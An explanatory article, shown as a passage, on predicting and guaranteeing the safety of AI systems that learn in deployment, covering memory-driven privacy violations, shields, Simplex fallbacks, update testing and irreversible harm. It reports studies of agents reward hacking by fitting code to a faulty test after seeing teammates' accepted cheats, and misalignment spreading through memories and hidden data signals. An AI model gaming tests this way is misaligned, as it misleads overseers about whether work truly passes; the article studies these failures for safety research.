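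They tested eight types of memory this way, using the Enron emails and simulated work at a medical practice and a university registrar's office. Violations caused by memory usually became more common as the memory grew. In the simulated offices, memories that searched widely through the past reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent events stayed at around 10% to 20%. The researchers chose some of the questions because they tended to cause trouble, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

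They also shuffled the order of the interactions. The upward trend mostly persisted, which suggests that for many memory designs a forecaster needs to know what an agent has stored but not the exact order it arrived in. This is some evidence against extreme sensitivity. One exception was a design that organises memories in a tree. Its violation rate dropped substantially when the order was fully random.

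The memory experiments apply more directly than the others to learning in deployment, because many agents already keep memories while their weights stay fixed, and the experiments used no attacker or deliberately bad training data. Their main weakness is that most of the work was simulated.

### What happens when only the context changes

An agent can also change abruptly because of something it has just read. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to report any task they could not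 complete as specified.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. For GPT-4.1, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%. With an empty record, 4 of 68 agents cheated, but 30 of 68 did when they were told in one sentence of their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

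These jumps violate the assumption that similar inputs lead to similar behaviour. They differ from chaos, in which differences grow over many updates. The effect also depended on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid did not change the agents' weights or, in most experiments, their lasting memory, so the results carry over to continual learning only if the habit of cheating persists. It did persist within one conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on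 the second.

New agents could nevertheless keep seeing the same cheat in a shared store of accepted work. Removing the label of approval would help only partly. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set causes lasting misalignment.

### Testing trajectories before release

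Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators test whole trajectories in sandboxes, controlled environments where many copies of a system can learn over long simulated deployments. The evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would pause the system's learning and measure its profile. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiment does this on a small scale for memory.

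A realistic sandbox is much harder to build. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers can create an artificial memory as large as a real one but will struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of work. For example, an agent may make a promise in March because of a complaint in January, then act on both in June.

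Cost also limits how far a learner's behaviour can be predicted. In the 2026 slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines half the world's adults each having an assistant that learns about their life, and argues that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually. Chan suggests cheaper checks that look for consistency instead of known right answers. For example, a self-driving car should respect traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. This check can still be used after the laws change, but a car that broke them equally by day and by night would pass it. Chan does not expect these methods to be sufficient.

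### Forecasting behaviour during use

The sandbox results could also be used to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change. The monitor would learn to predict the later profile from the state at each point on a trajectory and the interactions that followed. Pacchiardi and colleagues want it to report the uncertainty of its forecasts and to raise an alarm when a trajectory becomes harder to predict.

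Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a simpler monitor. Before an agent writes its answer, the monitor uses the question and the agent's retrieved memories to predict whether the answer will contain a violation. It caught 97.0% of violations in the simulated medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office. Its other reported scores imply that only about 54% of its alarms in the medical practice and 40% in the registrar's office were correct. The false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm just makes the agent answer without its memory. But the monitor predicts only the next answer, and deciding whether to leave learning switched on for a month requires a forecast over many updates.

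Researchers could also try to monitor the model's internals. If they knew which internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check after each batch of updates that those features were still there, perhaps before any change showed in its behaviour. Barez, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine modifies itself. He acknowledges that researchers do not yet have mature tools for such checks.

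The evidence on internal signals is mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict detailed differences in its alignment scores afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. Both results suggest some regularity. Rao and colleagues, however, tracked sudden changes of direction in the weights, which earlier research had linked to misalignment. They saw one in the first phase of training but none in later phases, so the signal did not reliably match the model's behaviour.

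### Designing learners that are easier to predict

Developers could also choose learning methods that make forecasts easier. A contractive update rule would help most, because it prevents small errors from growing and, if it contracts everywhere, pulls all copies that receive the same inputs onto one trajectory. One line of algebra shows that the running average is contractive, but Pacchiardi and colleagues offer contraction only as a promising direction for language models that change their own weights or notes. Even with contraction, if every copy learns from the same bad feedback, all of them will converge on the same bad behaviour.

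A learner's predictability also depends on its goals. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a learner rewarded for seeking novelty is more sensitive to small differences but visits more of its possible states, which helps testers find them. A learner that tries to avoid surprises is steadier but may settle into an attractor it cannot easily leave.

Gated adaptation limits how much a system can learn before people check it again. In the chaotic example above, a gate might pause the system's learning after 40 updates, before the forecast becomes useless at 46. To set that limit, engineers would first have to know how fast errors grow. Pausing this often is also close to approved retraining.

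A gate could also screen what the system learns from, but screening can fail. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a test in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. Memories in plain language are easier to inspect, but Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe even when they had learned only from harmless tasks. A reviewer reading those memories one at a time might have approved them all.

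Blocking a known route to bad behaviour may only delay it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises a model during training for changing internal features linked to emergent misalignment. The method worked well for one pass through the training data, but with longer training the misalignment gradually returned, apparently because the model could reach the same behaviour in other ways. A safeguard tested only for a short period may therefore fail in a system that keeps learning.

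Automatic pause and rollback would limit the damage from a bad forecast, but only after a monitor detects the problem. In the customer-service simulation, tests every ten rounds could have left up to ten rounds of bad refunds undetected, and restoring the agent's memory would not have recovered the money.

Returning to an earlier state may still work better than trying to correct the system. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories only as references and to decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. For a model that had trained itself, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, an agent with refusals among its memories became safer but also began to refuse harmless requests.

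### Can general-purpose learners be made predictable at all?

A sceptic could argue that these remedies will never be enough, because any system flexible enough to learn almost anything will also be chaotic or have undiscovered attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true, but say nobody can tell without evidence. They propose gathering it by testing the trajectories of today's systems and trying to build learners that are easier to evaluate. If those attempts keep failing, the sceptic's case becomes stronger.

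That is a good reason to do the research, but not to deploy the systems in the meantime. The experiments so far partly support forecasts of average drift, particularly for agents with memory, but none of them establishes a limit on what a general-purpose learner could end up doing. More successful tests would not establish one either, because that requires an argument covering every state the system can reach.

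For a narrow learner, such an argument can be short. The running average can't forecast 200 admissions, because its update rule only averages numbers between 0 and 80. Narrow learners are also easier to test, since engineers can run a complete set of checks after every update. If a task is safe only within firm limits, a general-purpose learner will need something outside it to enforce them, such as a runtime guard, a separate component that does not learn and blocks unsafe actions.

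## What can be guaranteed whatever the system learns?

A task can be safe even if nobody can predict how the learner will behave, provided something outside the learner limits what its outputs can cause. Some limits are physical, as with a pump that cannot deliver more than two litres a second whatever software runs it. Others come from a runtime guard that checks each action before it takes effect, or from a test that every update has to pass.

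These limits support guarantees of very different strength. For a learned controller that fills a water tank, engineers might be able to promise one of the following, from strongest to weakest:

- Every action is safe. The tank will never overflow, as long as the valve, the water supply and the sensors behave as assumed.
- Each update is probably safe. If a new version would overflow the tank in more than 1 in 1,000 fillings, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test.
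- The long-run average is acceptable. The share of fillings that overflow will settle near some target, although any particular filling may still flood the room.

### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The cost of heating depends on the water level, but nobody knows beforehand how, so a reinforcement learner tries to find the cheapest way to operate the valve.

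Engineers first write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. Here the level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve must meet its three-second minimum. They also write a coarse model of the tank that includes every way the level could change. A program then turns the rule and the model into a game in which an imaginary opponent picks any flow of water the model allows and the controller picks a valve position. The program finds the states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, however the opponent plays. The shield permits only actions certain to lead to another of those states.

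The game for this tank has 602 states, and the computer produced the shield in less than a second. The shield acts before the level breaks a limit, so it doesn't let the learner open the valve above 93 litres. If the valve opens at 93, three seconds at 2 litres a second could bring the level to 99. From 94 it could reach 100, which breaks the rule. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3.

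Engineers can put the shield in front of the learner to list safe actions, or behind it to replace unsafe ones. Either way, the proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so the tank won't overflow even if the learner changes its weights or forgets everything. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a simulated car, which never crashed with a shield but was still crashing at the end of the simulation without one. In the tank task, shielded learners also found the best policy sooner.

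The shield has to stay on after training, because a learner whose unsafe choices are always replaced may never stop making them. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on safe updates in reinforcement learning, warns that a shield can also hide that a learner has forgotten how to behave safely. Operators would see no accidents while the shield replaced more and more of the learner's choices, but they could detect the change by counting how often it intervenes.

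### Switching to a fallback

The Simplex architecture is an older arrangement whose original purpose fits learning in deployment well. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating them while they run. It combines a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified fallback, and a monitor switches control between them.

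The monitor has to act before an accident becomes unavoidable. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which contains the states where no accident has happened, from a smaller recovery region, which contains the states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is still in the safe region because it hasn't crashed, but no brakes could stop it in time. If a car can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs *v*²/2 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. At 8 metres from the wall, the recovery region therefore only includes speeds up to 4 metres per second.

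Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the basic procedure:

1. The monitor reads the current state and the action the untrusted controller wants.
2. It uses a model to calculate the next state.
3. If that state lies in the recovery region, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the fallback acts instead.

If the system starts in the recovery region, it can never leave, because approved actions and the fallback both lead to states inside it. The argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller behaves, so engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes.

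The controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and his F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

That system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make pilots do so. A guard can't guarantee anything once people disable it, so it has to leave the main controller alone until it really needs to intervene.

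The fallback doesn't always need to be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made during operation. The system keeps a recovery plan that has already passed the check and follows it if the fallback fails to produce a new one. In simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

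### Slowing down near the edge

Switching can be abrupt. If the tank's valve can open partway, a gentler guard could reduce the flow as the tank fills. Engineers can design one with a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which is positive when the state *x* is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative beyond it. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) require each action *u* to satisfy

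*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The margin *h* can shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly near the edge, and it cannot shrink at the edge.

For a tank at level *L*, let *h* = 100 − *L*. If water enters at *u* litres a second and none leaves, the margin shrinks at that rate, so *ḣ* = −*u*. With *α*(*h*) = 0.1*h*, the condition becomes

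*u* ≤ 0.1(100 − *L*).

The learner can use the full 2 litres a second until the volume reaches 80 litres. The limit then falls, to 1 litre a second at 90 litres and 0.1 at 99. The margin after *t* seconds is at least *e*^(−0.1*t*) times its starting value, so it never reaches zero.

If the learner proposes an action that isn't permitted, the guard substitutes the closest one that is. For the tank, this means taking the smaller of the proposed value and the permitted maximum, while a robot with many joints has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) restates the theorem behind the method, which covers any controller that satisfies the inequality and responds smoothly enough to changes in the state. Ames and colleagues add that if noise pushes a system slightly out of the safe set, the same condition drives it back. This helps when a car has strayed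 over a lane marking, but it doesn't recover water that has already spilled from a tank.

### What the guard depends on

All these proofs depend on a model of how the controlled system behaves. Suppose the water pressure rises and the open valve delivers 3 litres a second. Opening the valve at 93 litres could now bring the level to 102. The guarantee from Alshiekh and colleagues' shield no longer holds once the tank behaves in a way the model excludes. Engineers could assume a flow of up to 3 litres a second from the beginning and forbid opening the valve above 90 litres, but this would make the tank less useful, and they would still have to think of everything that might raise the flow.

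The sensors must work too. If the gauge reads 2 litres low, the shield may open the valve at a true level of 95, and the tank can reach 101. A margin covers small errors but not a stuck gauge. The F-16 system does not intervene when a supporting subsystem has failed, because a wrong attitude reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. That is sensible, but it leaves the pilot unprotected during the failure.

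A guard also needs a safe fallback to switch to. Closing a valve stops a tank from overflowing, but the tank eventually runs dry if the valve stays closed. A car can stop, but an aeroplane needs a fallback that keeps it flying, such as flying in a safe circle. Switching to the fallback is useless if the system is already in a state it can't recover from.

Finally, someone has to define the harm in terms a computer can check. "The level stays below 100 litres" is easy to check. But if the same learner also ran the heater, it could follow that rule and still let Legionella bacteria grow by keeping the water lukewarm to save energy.

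### Testing each update

Where engineers lack a good enough model for an every-action guarantee, they can test each new version and keep the old one unless the new one passes. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), build such a test into the learning algorithm. The user defines a measure of harm *g*, which is zero or less for an acceptable version, and chooses a permitted error rate *δ*. If *a*(*D*) is the version that algorithm *a* produces from data *D*, the algorithm must satisfy

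Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

With *δ* = 0.05, the algorithm may return an unacceptable version in no more than 1 run in 20. It splits its data in two, using one part to choose a candidate version and the other to calculate how harmful that candidate might plausibly be. The split is necessary because a version chosen for doing well on some data usually does less well on new data. If the second part of the data doesn't rule out unacceptable harm with enough confidence, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

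Thomas and colleagues tried this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, using the algorithm to choose insulin doses before meals. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. Their algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. But its constraint covered only the average amount of low blood sugar, so an approved policy could still cause a dangerous low on a particular day. Preventing that would require a separate limit on each dose.

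*SMC-ES* (2026) applies the same idea to controllers. It certifies, with a stated confidence, that a policy will break a safety constraint or earn less than a promised reward in at most a stated share of scenarios.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a version fails with probability *p* in each trial and has to get through *n* independent trials without a failure. It passes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

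*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16%. It takes about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that a version fails less than once in 100,000.

A system that updates every two hours produces 12 versions a day. Testing each version on 3,000 fresh trials takes 36,000 trials a day. If a simulated trial lasts one minute, 25 simulators have to run day and night. Testing on real patients would require 36,000 patients a day, which no hospital could supply.

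Developers could get by with fewer trials by reusing the same 3,000 for every version, but the result would gradually become unreliable, because versions that happen to suit those trials would survive and later versions would build on them. No number of trials can show how the controller handles a burst pipe if the simulator never includes one.

### Why approvals accumulate error

A test with a 5% error rate looks strict until it has to judge many updates. If 20 harmful updates come up one after another and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

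1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

That assumes all 20 are harmful. With only two harmful ones among them, the chance is about 10%.

Developers can compensate by making each test stricter. Allowing a 0.25% chance of error per test keeps the total for 20 updates at or below 5%, and raises the number of failure-free trials needed for each version from 3,000 to about 6,000. The number of trials per version grows slowly with the number of updates. Keeping the total below 5% over a year with 12 updates a day takes about 11,400 trials per version, but each version must be tested separately, which adds up to about 137,000 trials a day.

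Updates can also do harm even if no single test gives a badly wrong answer. In drug trials, researchers often have to show only that a new drug isn't much worse than the current one. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last, the standard falls, a problem medical statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for software that diagnoses patients.

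An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model detects) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than 0.05 and at least one of them improved. In one simulation, the developer repeatedly proposed models that were 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, switching the two measures each time. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the model before it, but every two successive updates lowered both measures by 0.0125. The table shows average results from 50 runs of 200 time steps. The count of approved models includes the original.

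| Approval rule | Models approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 1.0 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 9.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Compare with the original | 2.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| Compare with all approved models, within an error budget | 2.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 |

Under the rule based only on the latest model, the software went from missing 212 of every 1,000 sick patients at the start to missing 285 at the end. The error budget in the last row limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 steps.

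Comparing updates only with the original model worked in this simulation but did badly in another, where the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. This rule approved almost every model that beat the weak original, and both measures ended at 0.749, while the rule with the error budget reached 0.799. An update therefore has to compare well with both the original and the best version so far.

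The error budget made the rule slower to approve proposed models when they really were getting better, and the rule failed when the ranking of models kept changing with conditions. In the simulation of changing rankings, each proposed model was worse on average but looked better at certain times, and the rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the model that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that such tests control errors only if the data keep the same distribution, and it looks for methods that tolerate shifts. This is a serious weakness, because changing conditions are the main reason to let a system learn.

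Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic rule they studied could control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Guarantees about the average

Some learning algorithms come with guarantees that need no model and hold even if conditions change in the worst possible way. The price is that they cover only averages. One type limits regret, the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Suppose a controller chooses among 10 rules for operating the valve once a minute and can work out afterwards how each rule would have done. Let the loss be 1 if the tank overflows and 0 if it doesn't. A standard method, which picks rules at random but favours those that have done well, keeps expected regret after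 *T* choices among *N* rules below

√(*T* ln(*N*)/2).

After a million choices, or nearly two years, this comes to about 1,070. That is an excellent average, only about 0.1% worse than the best rule, but it permits more than 1,000 extra overflows. Regret can also stop growing after a disaster, because once the tank has burst, every rule does equally badly and the learner falls no further behind.

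Online conformal prediction has the same limitation. It attaches a range to each forecast and adjusts the width so that the truth falls outside in a chosen share of cases, *α*. If *q* is the half-width of the range, and *e* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, the update is

*q* ← *q* + *η*(*e* − *α*),

where *η* sets the size of the steps. Each miss widens the range and each hit narrows it a little. Adding up the updates over *T* forecasts shows that the average miss rate differs from *α* by exactly the total change in *q* divided by *ηT*. Since *q* can't grow or shrink without limit, that difference has to vanish over time.

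If forecasts of the tank's level are never wrong by more than 10 litres, and *α* = 1% and *η* = 0.1, then after 100,000 forecasts the miss rate is guaranteed to be within about 0.1 percentage points of 1%, however the water level changed. That still means roughly 1,000 misses, and they could all happen when the tank is nearly full.

An average can hide a decline in performance as well as a single disaster. In Feng and colleagues' first simulation, the rule that compared each model only with the latest one had an average sensitivity of 0.761 over the whole period but ended at 0.715. Average guarantees are still useful where single errors do little harm. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes two procedures that researchers at the FDA and the University of California, San Francisco developed for continually revising a medical risk model.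 The procedures guarantee that the revised model performs no worse than the original on average across patients, though not for any particular patient. Both outperformed the unchanged model in simulations and in a study on predicting the risk of chronic lung disease.

### Building guards from data

Much recent research tries to build shields without a complete model made by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small grid worlds, where a single command turns the program that defines the world into a formal model. The shield then keeps a simulated agent away from lava or a pursuer. No such program exists for a hospital ward or a busy street, so shields there have to rely on data, and their guarantees are weaker.

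*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) keeps the shield outside the learner, so developers can choose any learning algorithm. It uses some data to enlarge the set of states the shield treats as safe and other data to certify the result, much as Thomas and colleagues choose a candidate and test it on separate data. The shield still has a small probability of being wrong.

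*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of future harm to adjust the probabilities of a learner's actions so that expected harm stays within a budget. If the estimate is off by *Δ*, expected harm can exceed the budget by up to *γΔ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight given to harm one step later. With *γ* = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of up to 0.99. This possible excess shrinks to zero as the estimate improves, so the protection is weakest early in learning.

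*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, with a shield that keeps changing as new data arrive. The paper reports a trade-off between safety and exploration, because the learner has to try actions outside the shield's limits to find out whether they are safe. Such a shield is itself a continual learner, so it raises the same questions as the system it guards.

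*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea from steering to perception in autonomous vehicles, because a guard that can't detect a pedestrian won't brake for one. It points out that duplicating a learned component may not help, since both copies can make the same mistake. *SafeAdapt* instead tries to prove that an updated policy is safe before it is used, so that the learner doesn't need a shield to correct it. It notes that popular methods for preventing forgetting, which discourage large changes to the weights, don't provide such a proof.

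### Harms that no rule defines

All these guards rely on states that a computer can check, such as a water level or a square of lava. A computer can also check some of what language-model agents do. A bank can refuse any payment that would take an agent's total for the day above €500, so the agent can't lose more than that in a day, whatever it learns. The rule has to cover the total, because an agent limited only to €500 per payment could make a hundred payments. A mail server can block messages to addresses outside a company. That prevents email leaks to outsiders, but it doesn't stop the agent from emailing one employee's medical details to another.

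No one has a formal definition of misleading advice, manipulation or an unfair judgement of a job applicant. Developers can train a second model to recognise such harms, but it will make some errors. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor missed 3% of violations in the simulated medical practice. If an agent drifted until it attempted 1,000 violations, a similar monitor would miss about 30, and more if the violations were unlike those it had learned from.

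For such tasks, people can still put firm limits on what the agent can access. An assistant that drafts letters but can't send them won't send one to the wrong person, though it may still mislead the employee who reads the draft. Thomas and colleagues' tests don't solve this problem either, since they control only the harms a user has thought to measure.

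## Can the harm be undone?

If nobody can rule out a mistake, it matters whether people can undo it. To do so, they have to put right what the system did in the world and, separately, remove whatever it learned that led it to act that way.

Many tasks allow only one of these repairs. If a patient dies of an overdose because of the ward assistant's stored note about high doses, somebody can delete the note in seconds but can't reverse the death. With a music service, the harm is minor but the learning is hard to undo. A bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of a listener's time, but once the service has updated its weights on millions of skipped songs, its engineers can't easily isolate the effect of one bad week.

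### A scale for harm in the world

| Level | What people can do afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restored at little cost | Put things back as they were | An email in the wrong folder, a deleted file with a backup |
| Compensable | Make up for the loss, usually with money | A flooded room, a wrongly refused refund |
| Permanent | Neither | A death, a leaked medical record, an extinct species |

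How far a harm can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Deleting an irreplaceable file does permanent harm if nobody kept a copy. Compensation works only if the victims know what happened, and a job applicant may never learn that a faulty system rejected her.

Harm from systems that act tends to be harder to undo than harm from systems that only give advice. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a chatbot can correct a wrong answer, whereas a sent message or a completed payment may have consequences that persist whatever the agent does next. An early mistake can also limit later remedies. An agent that cancels a family's lease before checking that their new flat is available can't solve the problem by searching more carefully afterwards.

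Permanent harm can happen on a small scale. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing.

Harms that are negligible individually can add up to permanent damage. Suppose a hearing aid learns its wearer's preferred volume and turns itself up by half a decibel a month. No single day's use causes noticeable damage, but after two years the sound is 12 decibels louder, or about 16 times as intense, and hearing lost to noise does not come back. Small risks also add up. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day has a 97% chance of causing at least one death within a year. The level for a task should therefore reflect everything the system will do during its deployment.

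A shared update can make a harm harder to undo by copying it to every user. A maker can easily repay one customer who loses €50. If an update costs 10 million customers €50 each, the maker owes €500 million and may go bankrupt before it has paid them.

### Why trial and error fails

Suppose a machine has two unmarked buttons. One starts it safely and the other kills the operator. A learner that tries both is certain to press the fatal one. With no information about the buttons, a learner has an even chance of surviving its first choice, however intelligent it is. Its chance of surviving ten such machines is 1 in 1,024.

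*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The second action leads to a trap, which no later action can undo.

Suppose a learner has two buttons, one safe and one fatal. If it presses the safe one first, it should leave the other alone, but many algorithms favour untried actions. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes one, R-MAX, which adds a bonus to any action whose results are still uncertain. The bonus equals the highest possible reward, so it draws the learner towards the fatal button.

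Such algorithms have good mathematical guarantees because most learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake. Some proofs reset the learner to its starting point at regular intervals. Others assume it can get from any situation to any other. Still others make the assumption less obviously, by comparing the learner only with what it could still achieve from its current situation. By that measure, a learner in Hell scores perfectly because it can no longer do any better, and regret likewise stops growing once the water tank has burst.

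Without such assumptions, it is dangerous to guarantee that a learner will eventually find the best policy. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a proof that a learner with this guarantee in every possible environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy the learner.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed letting a learner explore only where it can probably get back. They call an environment ergodic if every state can be reached from every other, so the learner can eventually recover from any mistake. Most physical systems aren't ergodic, since a crashed helicopter can't repair itself. People allow for this when they learn. Skiers avoid valleys that have no lift out, and novice pilots keep a model helicopter so low that it will land safely if they cut the power.

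In their definition, a policy is safe at level *δ* if the learner, when recalled at a random time *T*, can return from its state *s*(*T*) to its home state *s*(0) with at least that probability:

Pr(return from *s*(*T*) to *s*(0)) ≥ *δ*.

Knowing that a way back exists doesn't guarantee that the system can find it. Suppose a rover can drive into a crater with one safe exit, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the rover can't tell which side the exit is on, it has only a 50% chance of getting out.

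Finding out whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check but also rules out some safe routes. In simulations that included Martian terrain, their method explored better than standard ones, which tended to get stuck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a later method that explores cautiously outwards from places known to be safe.

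Both methods need prior knowledge, either a realistic set of beliefs about the terrain or a safe place to start. The probability of returning also has to be very high if the learner goes out often. At *δ* = 0.99, the chance of returning from all of 100 independent trips is only 37%. A robot that can always get home may still injure someone on the way, so engineers have to treat any such injury as irreversible too.

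### Asking a mentor for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that a learner can avoid most of the danger if it can ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising an AI system. At each step the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows it what to do before it acts. Let *μ*(*t*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*. The chance of avoiding it throughout is the product

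*μ*(1) × *μ*(2) × … × *μ*(*T*).

Even if every factor is 0.9999, the product over 10,000 steps is only 37%. The learner's regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's own product. The aim is to bring total regret towards zero, not just the average per step.

A mentor alone isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many unrelated regions that the learner never gets advice about most of them. It has to guess in those regions, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

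The positive result needs two further assumptions:

- Advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor recommends an action in situation *x*′, using it in situation *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between them, for some constant *L*.
- The mentor follows a rule from a known set that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.

The learner gradually works out which rule the mentor follows. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help if not. If the threshold for "similar enough" is set to suit the planned number of steps, both the total regret and the share of decisions on which the learner asks for help approach zero as that number grows.

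Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to learners that must also earn reward in a world where their actions have lasting effects. They compare the learner with a mentor that started in the same place but acted independently, so a learner that falls into a trap is not judged only on how well it does afterwards. They prove that the number of requests over *T* steps grows no faster than about *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The table ignores the constants in the formula, so it illustrates the trend and does not predict actual workloads.

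| Measurements per situation | Share of decisions needing help, over a million steps | Over a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 18% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

A patient's age, weight and kidney function are three measurements, but a real medical record contains hundreds. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that with many measurements, the number of requests grows only slightly more slowly than the number of steps. They suggest that starting with existing data could help a lot, but say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations.

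### When the mentor is slow, absent or wrong

The proofs assume that the mentor's answer arrives before the learner has to act. A car at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres in the two seconds a driver takes to respond. Asking for help is therefore safe only if the system can wait without causing harm, as a dosing assistant often can, or has a fallback that takes over immediately.

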